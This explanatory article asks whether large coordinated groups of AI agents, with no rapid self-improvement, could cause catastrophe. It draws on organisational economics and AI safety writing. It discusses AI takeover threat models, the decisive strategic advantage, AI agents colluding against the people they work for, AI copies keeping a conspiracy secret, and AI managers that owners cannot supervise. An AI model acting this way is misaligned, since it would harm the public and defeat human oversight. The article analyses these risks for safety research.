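# Risks from coordinated groups of AI agents without rapid self-improvement

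## What are coordinated groups of AI agents, and why might they be dangerous?

A coordinated group of AI agents is a set of AI systems that share information, divide work and pursue common goals. Developers build these groups because several agents can finish jobs that one can't. Some researchers think a large group could also cause a catastrophe, even if none of its members were smarter than a capable person. Older accounts of AI catastrophe mostly describe a single system that improves itself until nobody can stop it. In the group scenario, the danger would come from the agents coordinating more closely than companies, armies or governments can.

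### Agents, copies and groups

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and acting on the results. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledge that it is not always clear which systems qualify.

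*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), describes four agents that together produce a financial analysis of a company, which none of them could do alone. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any task people routinely do.) An orchestrator, which is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, sends one agent to find market news and corporate filings. A second agent pulls the revenue and income figures out of the filings, a third runs code to look for trends, and the orchestrator writes up the result.

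Members of a group can be different models with different tools, or they can be copies, which are running instances of the same trained model. Training a leading model is very expensive, but as Hammond and colleagues point out, software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread that cost over millions of instances. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) notes that an operator can also copy an AI system's memory, so that a new instance starts with everything the old one learned on the job. The operator can halt instances when there is no work and resume them later, whereas an employer can neither copy nor pause a human engineer.

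The number of AI copies that could run depends on computing power. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends of the past decade (better chips, more spending on chips, and more efficient algorithms) and estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold each year. Ten more years of that growth would make it possible to run, for every AI instance running today, more instances than there are people alive. This is an extrapolation, and growth in spending may well slow down. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold over the decade.

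AI agents are coordinated when they fit their actions together, as drivers do when they all keep to the same side of the road. Having many agents with a common goal is not enough. Hammond and colleagues showed how coordination can fail between agents with the same goal. They trained one version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Both had the goal of clearing a path, but the pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, which would make agents more useful but could also make groups of them more dangerous.

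Cooperation is working together for mutual benefit, often despite different aims, as buyers and sellers do. Collusion is coordination between agents against the interests of the people they work for or deal with, and price-fixing is the textbook case. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices partly in response to competitors. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, profit margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The programs probably learned to keep prices high together. Programs that simple can hardly be said to intend anything, and this could have happened without their owners asking for it.

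Collusion and cooperation can look the same from outside, because both involve agents exchanging information, splitting up a task and sticking to an arrangement. The difference is who is harmed. Banning all coordination is therefore unattractive, as it would remove most of the benefits of using groups of agents. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in simulated markets, lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem. Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", so checking the agents one at a time is not enough either.

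### From one runaway system to many ordinary ones

The older scenario goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good, who imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Those activities include designing machines, so it could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces that concept to the paper. Researchers now call the loop recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is the fast version, in which the loop runs from human level to far beyond it in a short time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked the scenario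 out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system that came through such an explosion might plan, hack and invent better than all of humanity, and people would have to have given it the right goals on the first try because they would not get another.

Suppose there is no intelligence explosion, and AI systems become about as able as competent professionals and then improve only slowly. Their owners could still run enormous numbers of them. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, described a situation in which many AIs pursue shared goals, most plausibly because the same developer made them all. None of them would have to be superintelligent, but they might have a superhuman ability to coordinate and to put the group's interest before their own, if they had individual interests at all.

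Sotala asked whether such a system is a group or one big AI with many parts, and thought it a question of degree. The distinction means little if the members can share everything they know, and more if each has developed its own concepts and has to translate what the others send. The copies in a data centre today fall in between, since they start from the same model but each works from its own instructions and record of the task.

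Bostrom's book distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is an emulated brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as a biological one and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people cannot do at any speed, much as people do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general fields "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" (Bostrom, quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*). Adding members or organising them better improves its performance.

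The collective form has drawbacks that the other two lack. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, described them in *Superintelligence 5* (2014). A collective helps only when its members can work on separate parts of a task at the same time, and they spend effort keeping each other informed. Ten people searching the internet for the same fact will find it a bit sooner than one person would, while one person working at ten times the speed will find it in a tenth of the time. Grace also observed that existing collectives, such as companies and governments, move slowly compared with the people in them.

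A dangerous group of agents may or may not be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligent system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. Yet they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would meet that standard. A group whose members are no smarter than people could therefore be more capable than any of them, depending on how well they coordinate.

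"Without rapid self-improvement" is a condition for asking how much danger remains if an intelligence explosion never comes or comes late. The argument doesn't predict that AI will fail to improve itself, and that would be a poor forecast. Genewein and colleagues think the automation of AI research has only just begun, and nobody knows when it will run into obstacles. They treat collectives and recursive improvement as separate routes to superintelligence that can run at the same time and speed each other up. Bostrom also thought each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, so a capable enough collective might set off an explosion by turning to AI research.

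Critics often object that the classic story of AI risk depends on a long chain of events, all of which must happen. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) replied that several routes lead to the same outcome and any one of them would be enough, so showing that one is unlikely does not rule out the others. It is therefore worth considering coordinated groups without rapid self-improvement, since doubting an intelligence explosion is not enough to dismiss the risk from these groups.

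### How much power a catastrophe takes

In the classic scenario, the AI gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), argued that a sudden leap in intelligence would be sufficient for this but not necessary. The outcome depends on whether the AI's ability to attack in some field, such as biological weapons, overtakes humanity's ability to defend itself there. If attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge could be enough.

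Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) set a lower threshold. It defined a major strategic advantage as a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophic risk is one that might do serious damage to human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. The ten million figure is a convention, and little depends on the exact number.

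The simplest reason AI agents might be dangerous is that causing enormous harm does not require enormous intelligence. A person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a country's nuclear arsenal could start a world war. Sotala therefore looked for "crucial capabilities" that would make an AI dangerous even if it were mediocre at everything else. The main candidates were social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good the AI would have to be at these depends on how good the defences are, so there is no fixed level of capability at which it becomes dangerous.

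An AI that expects to become all-powerful has a strong reason to wait before attempting a takeover. But if it has rivals, the longer it waits, the more likely one of them is to move first, so an early attempt with poor odds may look better than none. Such an attempt could kill hundreds of millions of people even if it failed. Sotala added that a disaster on this scale could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, leaving the world less able to cope with the next AI project that goes wrong.

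Causing a catastrophe would require much less of a group of AI agents than dominating the world and surviving in it. To dominate and survive, the group would have to keep power stations and factories running after people had stopped doing so, which it would not need to do to cause a catastrophe.

### The idea since 2016, and the claims it rests on

In posts from 2016, Sotala treated collaborating AIs as a separate scenario from a single runaway system. Alex Mennen argued in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (2017) that an AI might become able to take over the world before it was good enough at AI research to start an intelligence explosion. In 2018, Sotala listed "collective takeoff" in a table of possible sources of AI power, separately from the ways a single AI could take off. Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that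 AIs with only human-level ability could defeat humanity through numbers and resources. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues proposed that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork AGI", in a network of narrower agents rather than in any single agent. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues named multi-agent collectives as one of four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence.

Behind these different versions are three claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

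One concern is that AI agents can coordinate better than people. Tomašev and colleagues give the usual reasons: agents can exchange information very quickly, copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting aims, and an orchestrator can deal with every member directly, where a human organisation would need layers of managers. However, human groups benefit greatly from having members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues call it an open question whether a group of near-identical models gets the same benefit.

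Another is that a group with this advantage could do great harm. Whether it could depends as much on the agents' abilities as on their teamwork. It also depends on the world's defences and on how much access people have given the agents to money, computers and machinery. A group might be very good at dividing up software projects and still have no way to gain a major strategic advantage.

The last claim is that the group would have a reason to do it. The agents might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Karnofsky deliberately set this question aside. He assumed that AIs "for some weird reason" coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asked only whether they would succeed, so he also took most of the claim about coordination for granted. The motive could instead come from people who direct a group towards harm. A group could also do damage that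 no agent or person intended because, as Hammond and colleagues warn, agents in combination may develop dangerous capabilities or goals that none of them has alone.

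## Why do human organisations find it hard to act as one?

Whether AI agents could coordinate better than people depends partly on how well people coordinate, which economists and political scientists have studied for most of a century. A large organisation can usually do more than a small one, but not in proportion to its size. People garble orders as they pass them on, and they have aims of their own. Even when everyone would gain from a joint effort, many leave the work to others.

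### Why one firm does not make everything

Economists in the 1930s mostly described an economy coordinated by prices. Workers, for instance, move to where work pays better. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) pointed out that companies do not work like this on the inside. A worker changes departments because a manager orders it. If prices can coordinate production, it isn't obvious why anyone needs managers.

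Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces these contracts with a single one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions, within limits, for a wage. This is most useful when the employer doesn't yet know what work will be needed. For example, a company that hires a clerk for a year doesn't have to list in advance every letter the clerk will write.

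Coase thought these savings don't lead to one enormous firm because the cost of managing rises as a firm grows. Managers have more to arrange and make more mistakes about where workers and machines would be most useful, especially if the firm operates in many places or does many different things. A firm therefore grows until arranging one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm.

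That point moves with technology. Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger because it made managing at a distance cheaper. He added in a footnote that it also makes dealing with outsiders cheaper, and that firms would shrink if this effect were stronger. In *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a summary of a 2002 doctoral thesis, Canbäck noted that no American business then had more than a million employees or ten levels of hierarchy, and took this as a sign of some limit. Amazon has since passed a million employees, so any limit is not a fixed number.

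In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) gave a reason why the people at the top make more mistakes as an organisation grows. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place: a machine is standing idle, or a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Nobody has all of this knowledge, and much of it goes out of date before anyone could report it. Statistics don't solve the problem, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter. Hayek was arguing against central planning of whole economies, but the head office of a large company has the same difficulty. It must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", who knows the local facts but not what everyone else is doing.

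In a market, prices supply some of the missing information. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price goes up and tens of thousands of users economise, most of them without knowing why. Nobody has to give an order, but prices cannot get people to carry out a plan. For that, people have to send each other instructions and reports.

### What a chain of command loses

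In experiments published in 1920 and 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied what happens to messages that pass through many people. Each participant retold a passage to the next. Names and numbers were usually lost within a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites, yet the participants could be quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Bartlett also had eighteen people copy a drawing of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

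In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson used these results to explain why firms stop growing, in a model that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restated and extended. The model measures control loss, which is the part of a leader's intention that disappears as orders and reports pass through a hierarchy. It needs three quantities:

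- N, the number of workers at the bottom
- s, the span of control, or the number of subordinates one manager directs
- α (alpha), the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out

An order changes hands h times on its way to the workers, where h is the logarithm of N to the base s, rounded up. If every hand-over keeps the same fraction α of what it receives, and nobody recovers what was lost earlier, the share of the leader's intention that reaches the workers is α^h.

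In a company with 10,000 workers where each manager can direct seven people, the workers need 1,429 supervisors, the supervisors need 205 managers, and above them come 30 more, then 5, then the chief executive. An instruction from the chief executive is therefore handed down five times before it reaches the workers. If each hand-over keeps 90% of the intention, 59% of what the chief executive wanted gets done (0.9^5 = 0.59). These percentages are only illustrative. The same arithmetic gives the following results for companies of other sizes.

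| Workers | Levels of management | Share surviving at 90% per hand-over | Share surviving at 99% per hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 43% | 92% |

Giving each manager more subordinates removes levels, but each subordinate then gets less attention. With 14 subordinates per manager, the company of 10,000 needs only four levels, and 66% of the intention survives if each hand-over preserves 90% of it. But if the thinner supervision lowers that 90% to 87%, only 57% survives, and the company would have done better to keep the extra level.

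Control loss limits the size of a firm because costs grow faster than useful work. When the company above adds a level, its wage bill grows about sevenfold, but its useful output grows only 6.3 times (seven times an α of 0.9). At some size, another level costs more than it brings in. The closer α is to 1, the larger the most profitable size, and if α were exactly 1, the model would have no size limit. A group of AI copies might have an α closer to 1 than a group of people does.

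The model depends on the assumption that nobody recovers lost information. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors need not accumulate like this, and that with effective monitoring an organisation could grow indefinitely. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz had argued in 1978 that a hierarchy puts no limit on a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments, but they seem too quick to dismiss Marris and Mueller's. A chief executive who visits the factory floor or reads customers' complaints recovers some of the information the chain has lost. The model is best read as showing how quickly small losses multiply when nobody does this.

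The paper's own extension simulates one manager and one subordinate over a hundred rounds of orders and reports. Both are honest and want the same thing. But the manager's picture of the situation is slightly wrong, which leads to slightly wrong questions, and the answers make the picture worse. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly and never recovered. The paper concludes that every organisation must eventually become uncontrollable. But in an earlier version, where the answers got worse only in proportion to the questions, control rose and fell without collapsing. The collapses appeared after that assumption was replaced with one the paper presents as more realistic, so the simulation is weak evidence for a claim about every organisation.

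Without a chain of command, an organisation in which everyone can talk to everyone has far more possible channels of communication. A group of n people contains n(n-1)/2 pairs, so there are 45 possible channels for ten people, 4,950 for a hundred and almost 50 million for 10,000. The hierarchy in the example connects the same 10,000 workers with fewer than 12,000 links. Nobody in a large group uses all the possible channels, but people have to know which to use. In a law partnership, for instance, nobody needs to give orders, but each partner has to know who is an expert in what and who has time to help. As the partnership grows, the partners appoint someone to keep track of this, and when one person can no longer manage it, the partnership needs layers of management too.

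### When people have their own aims

Williamson's losses would occur even if everybody in the company wanted exactly what the chief executive wanted, but in practice their aims differ. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analysed what happens when one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do a job that involves making some decisions. ("Agent" here is the economists' term and does not refer to AI.) An agency cost is what the parties lose because the agent's aims differ from the principal's.

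Jensen and Meckling divided this cost into three parts. Suppose a restaurant owner hires a manager. The owner pays an accountant to check the books, which is a monitoring cost. The manager puts down a deposit that the owner may keep if money goes missing, and whatever this costs the manager is a bonding cost. The manager still gives the best shifts to a cousin who is a poor waiter, and the profit the owner loses as a result is the residual loss. The owner could reduce that loss by checking more often, but beyond some point the checks would cost more than they saved.

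In 1776, Adam Smith accused company managers of watching over other people's money less carefully than their own. Jensen and Meckling's paper deals mainly with this problem between shareholders and top managers, but they thought it existed at every level of every organisation and in all cooperative work, including their own work on the paper. In a large organisation, the people who do the checking are employees too, and someone has to check them. AI agents that truly shared one goal would avoid much of this expense.

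### Why people with a common interest often fail to act on it

Many groups, such as farmers who would all benefit from the same law, have a common interest but no one at the top who can give orders. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued against the assumption, once common among social scientists, that such groups would act on their interests much as a single person does. Unless the group is small or something forces or rewards its members individually, Olson wrote, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". This is true even if every member agrees on the goal and on how to reach it.

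Human organisations find it hard to act as one because their members can free-ride, leaving others to bear the cost of a benefit they will share even if they don't contribute. Suppose every $10 a member spends on a campaign produces $30 of benefits, shared equally across the group. In a group of two, each member gets back $15, so contributing is worthwhile. In a group of 1,000, a member gets back three cents. If all 1,000 contributed, each would receive $30 for $10, but each does better still by keeping the $10 and hoping the others pay.

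Small groups partly escape the problem, although Olson expected them to put in less effort than would be best for all their members. He also noticed that the largest member tends to carry more than its share of the burden because it has the most to gain. Large groups need what Olson called a special device to make members contribute. Labour unions, for example, usually needed some form of compulsory membership to survive.

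Large groups aren't always at a disadvantage. In the example, each person's share shrinks because more people divide the benefit. But some benefits, such as clean air, don't shrink when more people share them. A larger group is then more likely to include a few people who care enough, or are rich enough, to pay for everyone, so it may do as well as a small group or better.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalled that Olson's argument came to be known as the "zero contribution thesis". Her own research counts against it in that blunt form. She and her colleagues studied people who shared groundwater in California, irrigation systems in Nepal and forests in many countries. Many of these groups had worked out their own rules for using the resource, without a government to impose them or private owners to divide it up. In laboratory experiments, anonymous participants who could not communicate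 took too much from a common pool, as the theory predicts. When the researchers let them talk, they took less and earned more, although nothing bound them to keep their promises. Groups can therefore often overcome free-riding, at least where their members can talk to one another and learn whom to trust. Most of Ostrom's examples concern people with a lasting stake in one local resource, and strangers who want to overthrow a government may have no such stake in common.

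### Why revolts stall, and then spread

Joining a riot or a strike is safer when many others have already joined. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used this to show that the outcome may depend very little on what most people want. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero will riot alone, while a cautious person might wait until 80 people in a crowd of 100 have started.

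Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in a square, each of whom would join a riot once a certain number of others were rioting. These thresholds ranged from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

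If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). For example, when 60% are rioting, the share rioting a moment later is the share with a threshold of 60% or less. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the second crowd that happens at 1%, because only one person has a threshold of 1% or lower.

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, offered an explanation for them in politics. People who dislike their government often pretend to support it, which Kuran called preference falsification. In his model, they weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of hiding what they think. They ignore the effect on the outcome because one person's choice barely changes it. As the opposition appears to grow, joining it becomes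 safer, and those who hate the government most switch first. This makes the opposition look larger still.

Because people hide their opinions, nobody can see how close a government is to falling. In September 1977 the CIA judged Iran to be an island of stability and the Shah's position to be very secure. The Shah fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Kuran found that the French Revolution and the Russian Revolution of February 1917 were similarly unexpected. The East European revolutions of 1989, which came the same year as his paper, also surprised almost everyone.

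Theories of this kind are hard to test because no one can measure the thresholds beforehand, and because a theory of surprising revolutions naturally draws its examples from revolutions that surprised people. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* describes a computer simulation built to check whether Kuran's mechanism could produce the pattern seen in real politics, where such cascades are rare but sweeping. The simulation produced that pattern only after its designers added refinements of their own.

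### How far these frictions protect people

These difficulties hinder terrible projects as well as good ones. Someone who wants to seize a country or poison a city's water usually needs other people's help, and any of those people may reveal the plan, refuse to take part or look for a better offer.

Secrets can quickly become harder to keep as a group grows. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has a 1% chance of giving it away in a given year, independently of the others. A conspiracy of ten then has about a 90% chance of lasting the year undetected. For a hundred members the chance is 37%, and for a thousand it is less than one in 20,000. The 1605 plot to blow up the English Parliament failed after someone sent a warning letter to a lord who would have been in the building.

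Rulers depend on people who can refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on the crowds joined them instead, and within days the Tsar had abdicated. Mutinies have thresholds too, since the first soldier to refuse takes a much greater risk than the hundredth. Cartels have Olson's problem. All the members want a high price, but each can earn more by quietly selling extra. Members of the oil cartel OPEC, for example, have often pumped more than they agreed to.

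Control loss makes an organisation weaker than the sum of its members, but large organisations are still far stronger than small ones, and an army that wastes 40% of its effort can still destroy a city. In Williamson's model, a company of 100 workers puts the effort of 73 people into what its leader wants, and a company of 10,000 puts in the effort of 5,900.

Governments can also use the coercion and rewards that Olson thought large groups needed. In Rwanda in 1994, officials and militia leaders organised the killing of at least half a million people in about a hundred days, much of it with machetes. They threatened people who refused to take part and let participants take the victims' property. Organisations can also keep secrets for a long time when they profit from doing so. American tobacco companies had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused cancer, but they publicly disputed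 it for decades.

These frictions hinder resistance as much as they hinder wrongdoing. People who would all be better off without a dictator can each wait for somebody else to take the risk of resisting, while a small organised minority holds on to power. If Kuran is right, many of those who carry out a hated government's orders would abandon it if they knew how many others felt the same way.

Poor coordination can even cause disaster. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials afraid of disappointing their superiors greatly exaggerated their harvests. The government took grain from the villages based on those reports and kept exporting it, and tens of millions of people died in the famine. The economist Kenneth Boulding warned that the leaders of large authoritarian organisations may operate in "purely imaginary worlds".

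## Would copies of one AI model work together better than people do?

Copies of one AI model would probably avoid some problems that hold back large human organisations. A developer has to train the model only once, the copies can exchange far more information than people can, and they start with the same dispositions. But people can give copies conflicting instructions, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. A group of copies might therefore be much better than a human organisation at some jobs and little better than a single agent at others.

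### Copying, memory and speed

A company that needs another good engineer has to find one, persuade them to join and wait while they learn how the company works. To add an AI engineer, it would only need the computing power to run another copy. Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagined Google with a million software engineers, all copied from its best. Because the cost of training would be spread across all the copies, the firm could afford to train the original in more subjects than any person could master. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and put it on a thousand projects at once. Patel gave the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right about how such firms will work.

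Copies could also share more of what they learn on the job than people can. Hayek's "man on the spot" can report only a little of what he knows, but an AI agent can hand over a complete record of what it saw and did. Genewein and colleagues add that identical copies could share the learning itself. Training makes small adjustments to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a developer can average the adjustments from many copies' separate experiences. But records have limits as teaching material, since one might show that an experienced trader sold a share without showing what the trader knew. A central agent would still have to work out which of a million reports mattered.

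More computing power can make an AI system think faster, which is especially useful for managers because everyone else waits for their decisions. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a future society of emulated human minds, Hanson (2016) expected managers to run at high speed and so direct more subordinates. Speed helps less when the work depends on the physical world, because a fast manager still has to wait for concrete to set or for a customer to reply.

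### Fewer layers of management

Human organisations need many layers of management partly because people speak, read and listen slowly. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 workers, 59% of the chief executive's intention remained after five levels of management. If one agent could direct 1,000 others, two levels would be enough, and 81% would remain if each hand-over still preserved 90%.

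Patel would go further and replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive. The copies would set the strategy for every product, check every change to the company's software and answer every customer, and a central version would absorb what they learned. Patel thought a company of Google's size could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for its chief executive alone.

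Patel also expected future models to exchange internal representations directly instead of using words, with almost no misunderstandings. That is a guess about systems nobody has built. Today's agents mostly send each other text, which can be as ambiguous for them as for people. Sending everything may not be desirable, either. Patel conceded that having to put things into words forces the sender to work out what matters. Genewein and colleagues report a similar argument, that people developed rich mental models of the world and of one another because they can communicate so little.

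### Workers with the same aims

Human firms pay accountants to check on managers because managers have aims of their own. Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that copies of one AI would save most of this expense if they were all trying to do what the same person wanted. Such copies could also believe each other's budget requests, whereas in a human company a department head who needs $1 million may ask for $1.5 million, expecting a cut, and the finance director has to guess the true figure.

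Shared aims would also remove the reason to free-ride. In the earlier campaign example, a copy that cared about the whole group's gain would spend the $10 even if it received little of the benefit itself. But if each copy cared only about its own share, the copies would face Olson's problem just as people do, however alike they were.

Copies might also keep secrets better than people do. In a passage that a commenter quoted under Dai's post, Bostrom pointed out that an AI with perfectly loyal parts has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. Large human conspiracies tend to leak because any member might independently give the plan away, but copies do not behave independently. If the model is not disposed to reveal the plan, a thousand copies might keep it almost as safely as one. But if some situation would lead one copy to confess, it would probably lead others to do the same. Investigators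 could put a single copy through thousands of staged situations and learn something about all the copies.

### How large could an AI-run organisation grow?

Large companies have an advantage in many industries, for example because a factory costs the same to design however much it produces. Dai's post argued that firms could grow much larger than today's if copies of one AI removed the coordination costs that come from conflicting aims. Looking only at efficiency, Dai saw no reason why copies of one system shouldn't run the entire economy. Some governments might notice this, take over all their country's productive resources and put them under one AI loyal to a leader or a small group. Other countries would then have trouble competing.

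The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, objected that aims are only part of the problem. In the large companies where Shah had worked, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too big and complicated for any employee to understand easily, not that employees were disloyal. Explaining the whole plan to every AI worker might also take a lot of resources. Dai replied that the firm could let its divisions run like separate companies, with a chief executive who stepped in only when coordinating them was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger problem, while Dai remained somewhat unsure. Neither had measurements to settle the question. Dai also recalled that many intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, again on theoretical grounds.

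Like the telephone in Coase's example, AI would also make it cheaper for firms to deal with outsiders, which favours smaller firms. But it could well save more inside the firm if copies there can trust each other while outsiders still have to write contracts and check up on one another.

Patel expected much larger firms but doubted that a single one would take over everything. A company needs an outside test of whether its plans work, which profits and losses provide. Without that test, a huge firm could drift from what customers want. Copies would have less reason than frightened officials to exaggerate a harvest, but they could all believe the same wrong figure. Patel also warned that agency problems between the firm and its shareholders would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the business while shareholders would know no more than they do now. A group of AI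 agents could therefore be well coordinated and still be very hard for its human owners to supervise.

### The older argument about emulated minds

Before language models existed, researchers made much the same argument about whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that would reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) described how copies of one emulated person might form a superorganism, a group of related emulations all willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

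The members' willingness to be deleted would make the group more productive. An operator could save the emulation when it was rested and concentrating, start a fresh copy from that saved state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. No copy would work while tired or bored, and Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over.

The same procedure could keep the copies loyal. The operator would test the saved version in staged situations, inspect its software, and replace each copy before new experiences could change its values. Billions of copies could then staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with as many as one police officer for every other resident. Unlike the Tsar's soldiers in Petrograd, these soldiers would not join the protesters. Shulman thought such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state. A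 superorganism might also be more willing to start a nuclear war, because losing 90% of its members would matter little if it could replace them afterwards.

Developers already run AI agents in a somewhat similar way. Each agent starts from the same saved weights, and many stop when the job is done. Agents that work for weeks, or keep memories from one job to the next, have more opportunity to diverge.

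Hanson disagreed in a reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, writing that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one mind. If the operator instead uses a single version for every job, it will do each job worse than a specialist would, and the group will have fewer new ideas. Finding and removing differences in values might also take a lot of resources. Hanson added that property rights, contracts and trade already provide many of the gains Shulman described. He expected emulations to form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but ones far smaller than a civilisation.

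In *The Age of Em*, Hanson develops this view. He expects emulations to trust their clan, meaning all the copies of one original person, more than people trust their families or even identical twins. He also expects firms to be larger and better managed than today's. But he thinks nepotism within clans will cause more trouble than family nepotism does now, and that teams will mix members who know different things and think differently. Similar nepotism among AI agents could lead to collusion. If a buyer and a supplier both used agents built on the same model, the agents might favour each other over the companies they worked for.

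Dai thought AI copies could form larger groups than emulations. Different jobs suit different people, so the best team of emulations would come from several originals with different values. A developer could instead train copies of one AI for different jobs and probably keep their values the same. But this training might change their values. The two versions of GPT-3.5 that got in each other's way in front of an ambulance had started as the same model, and further training on local driving habits was enough to make them fail.

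### The same model can have different goals

What a copy tries to do depends on its weights, its instructions, whom it is working for and what has happened so far in the task. If a developer trains a model to be loyal to whoever is using it, every copy has the same disposition, but a copy working for a landlord will argue for a higher rent while the tenant's copy argues for a lower one. Copies are most likely to share goals when one person or company directs them all, or when training has given the model a goal that doesn't depend on who is using it.

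*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether AI models cooperate more when they believe they are playing against themselves. Two models played 20 rounds of a game in which each received ten points per round and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so a player got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, and the other player also got 0.8. In half the games, the models were told only that they were playing another AI agent. In the rest, they were told that their opponent was the same model, although it was from another company.

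The effect depended on the other instructions. Telling the models that they were playing against themselves lowered their contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points per round on average when both had orders to put collective welfare first, but raised them by two to three points when both had orders to maximise their own score. When Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked the models to explain their choices, most of the differences shrank to less than a point. These were 2025 models in a very simple game, so the result is weak evidence about how well today's agents cooperate on real work. It is still evidence against the idea that models cooperate automatically once they are told they are dealing with themselves.

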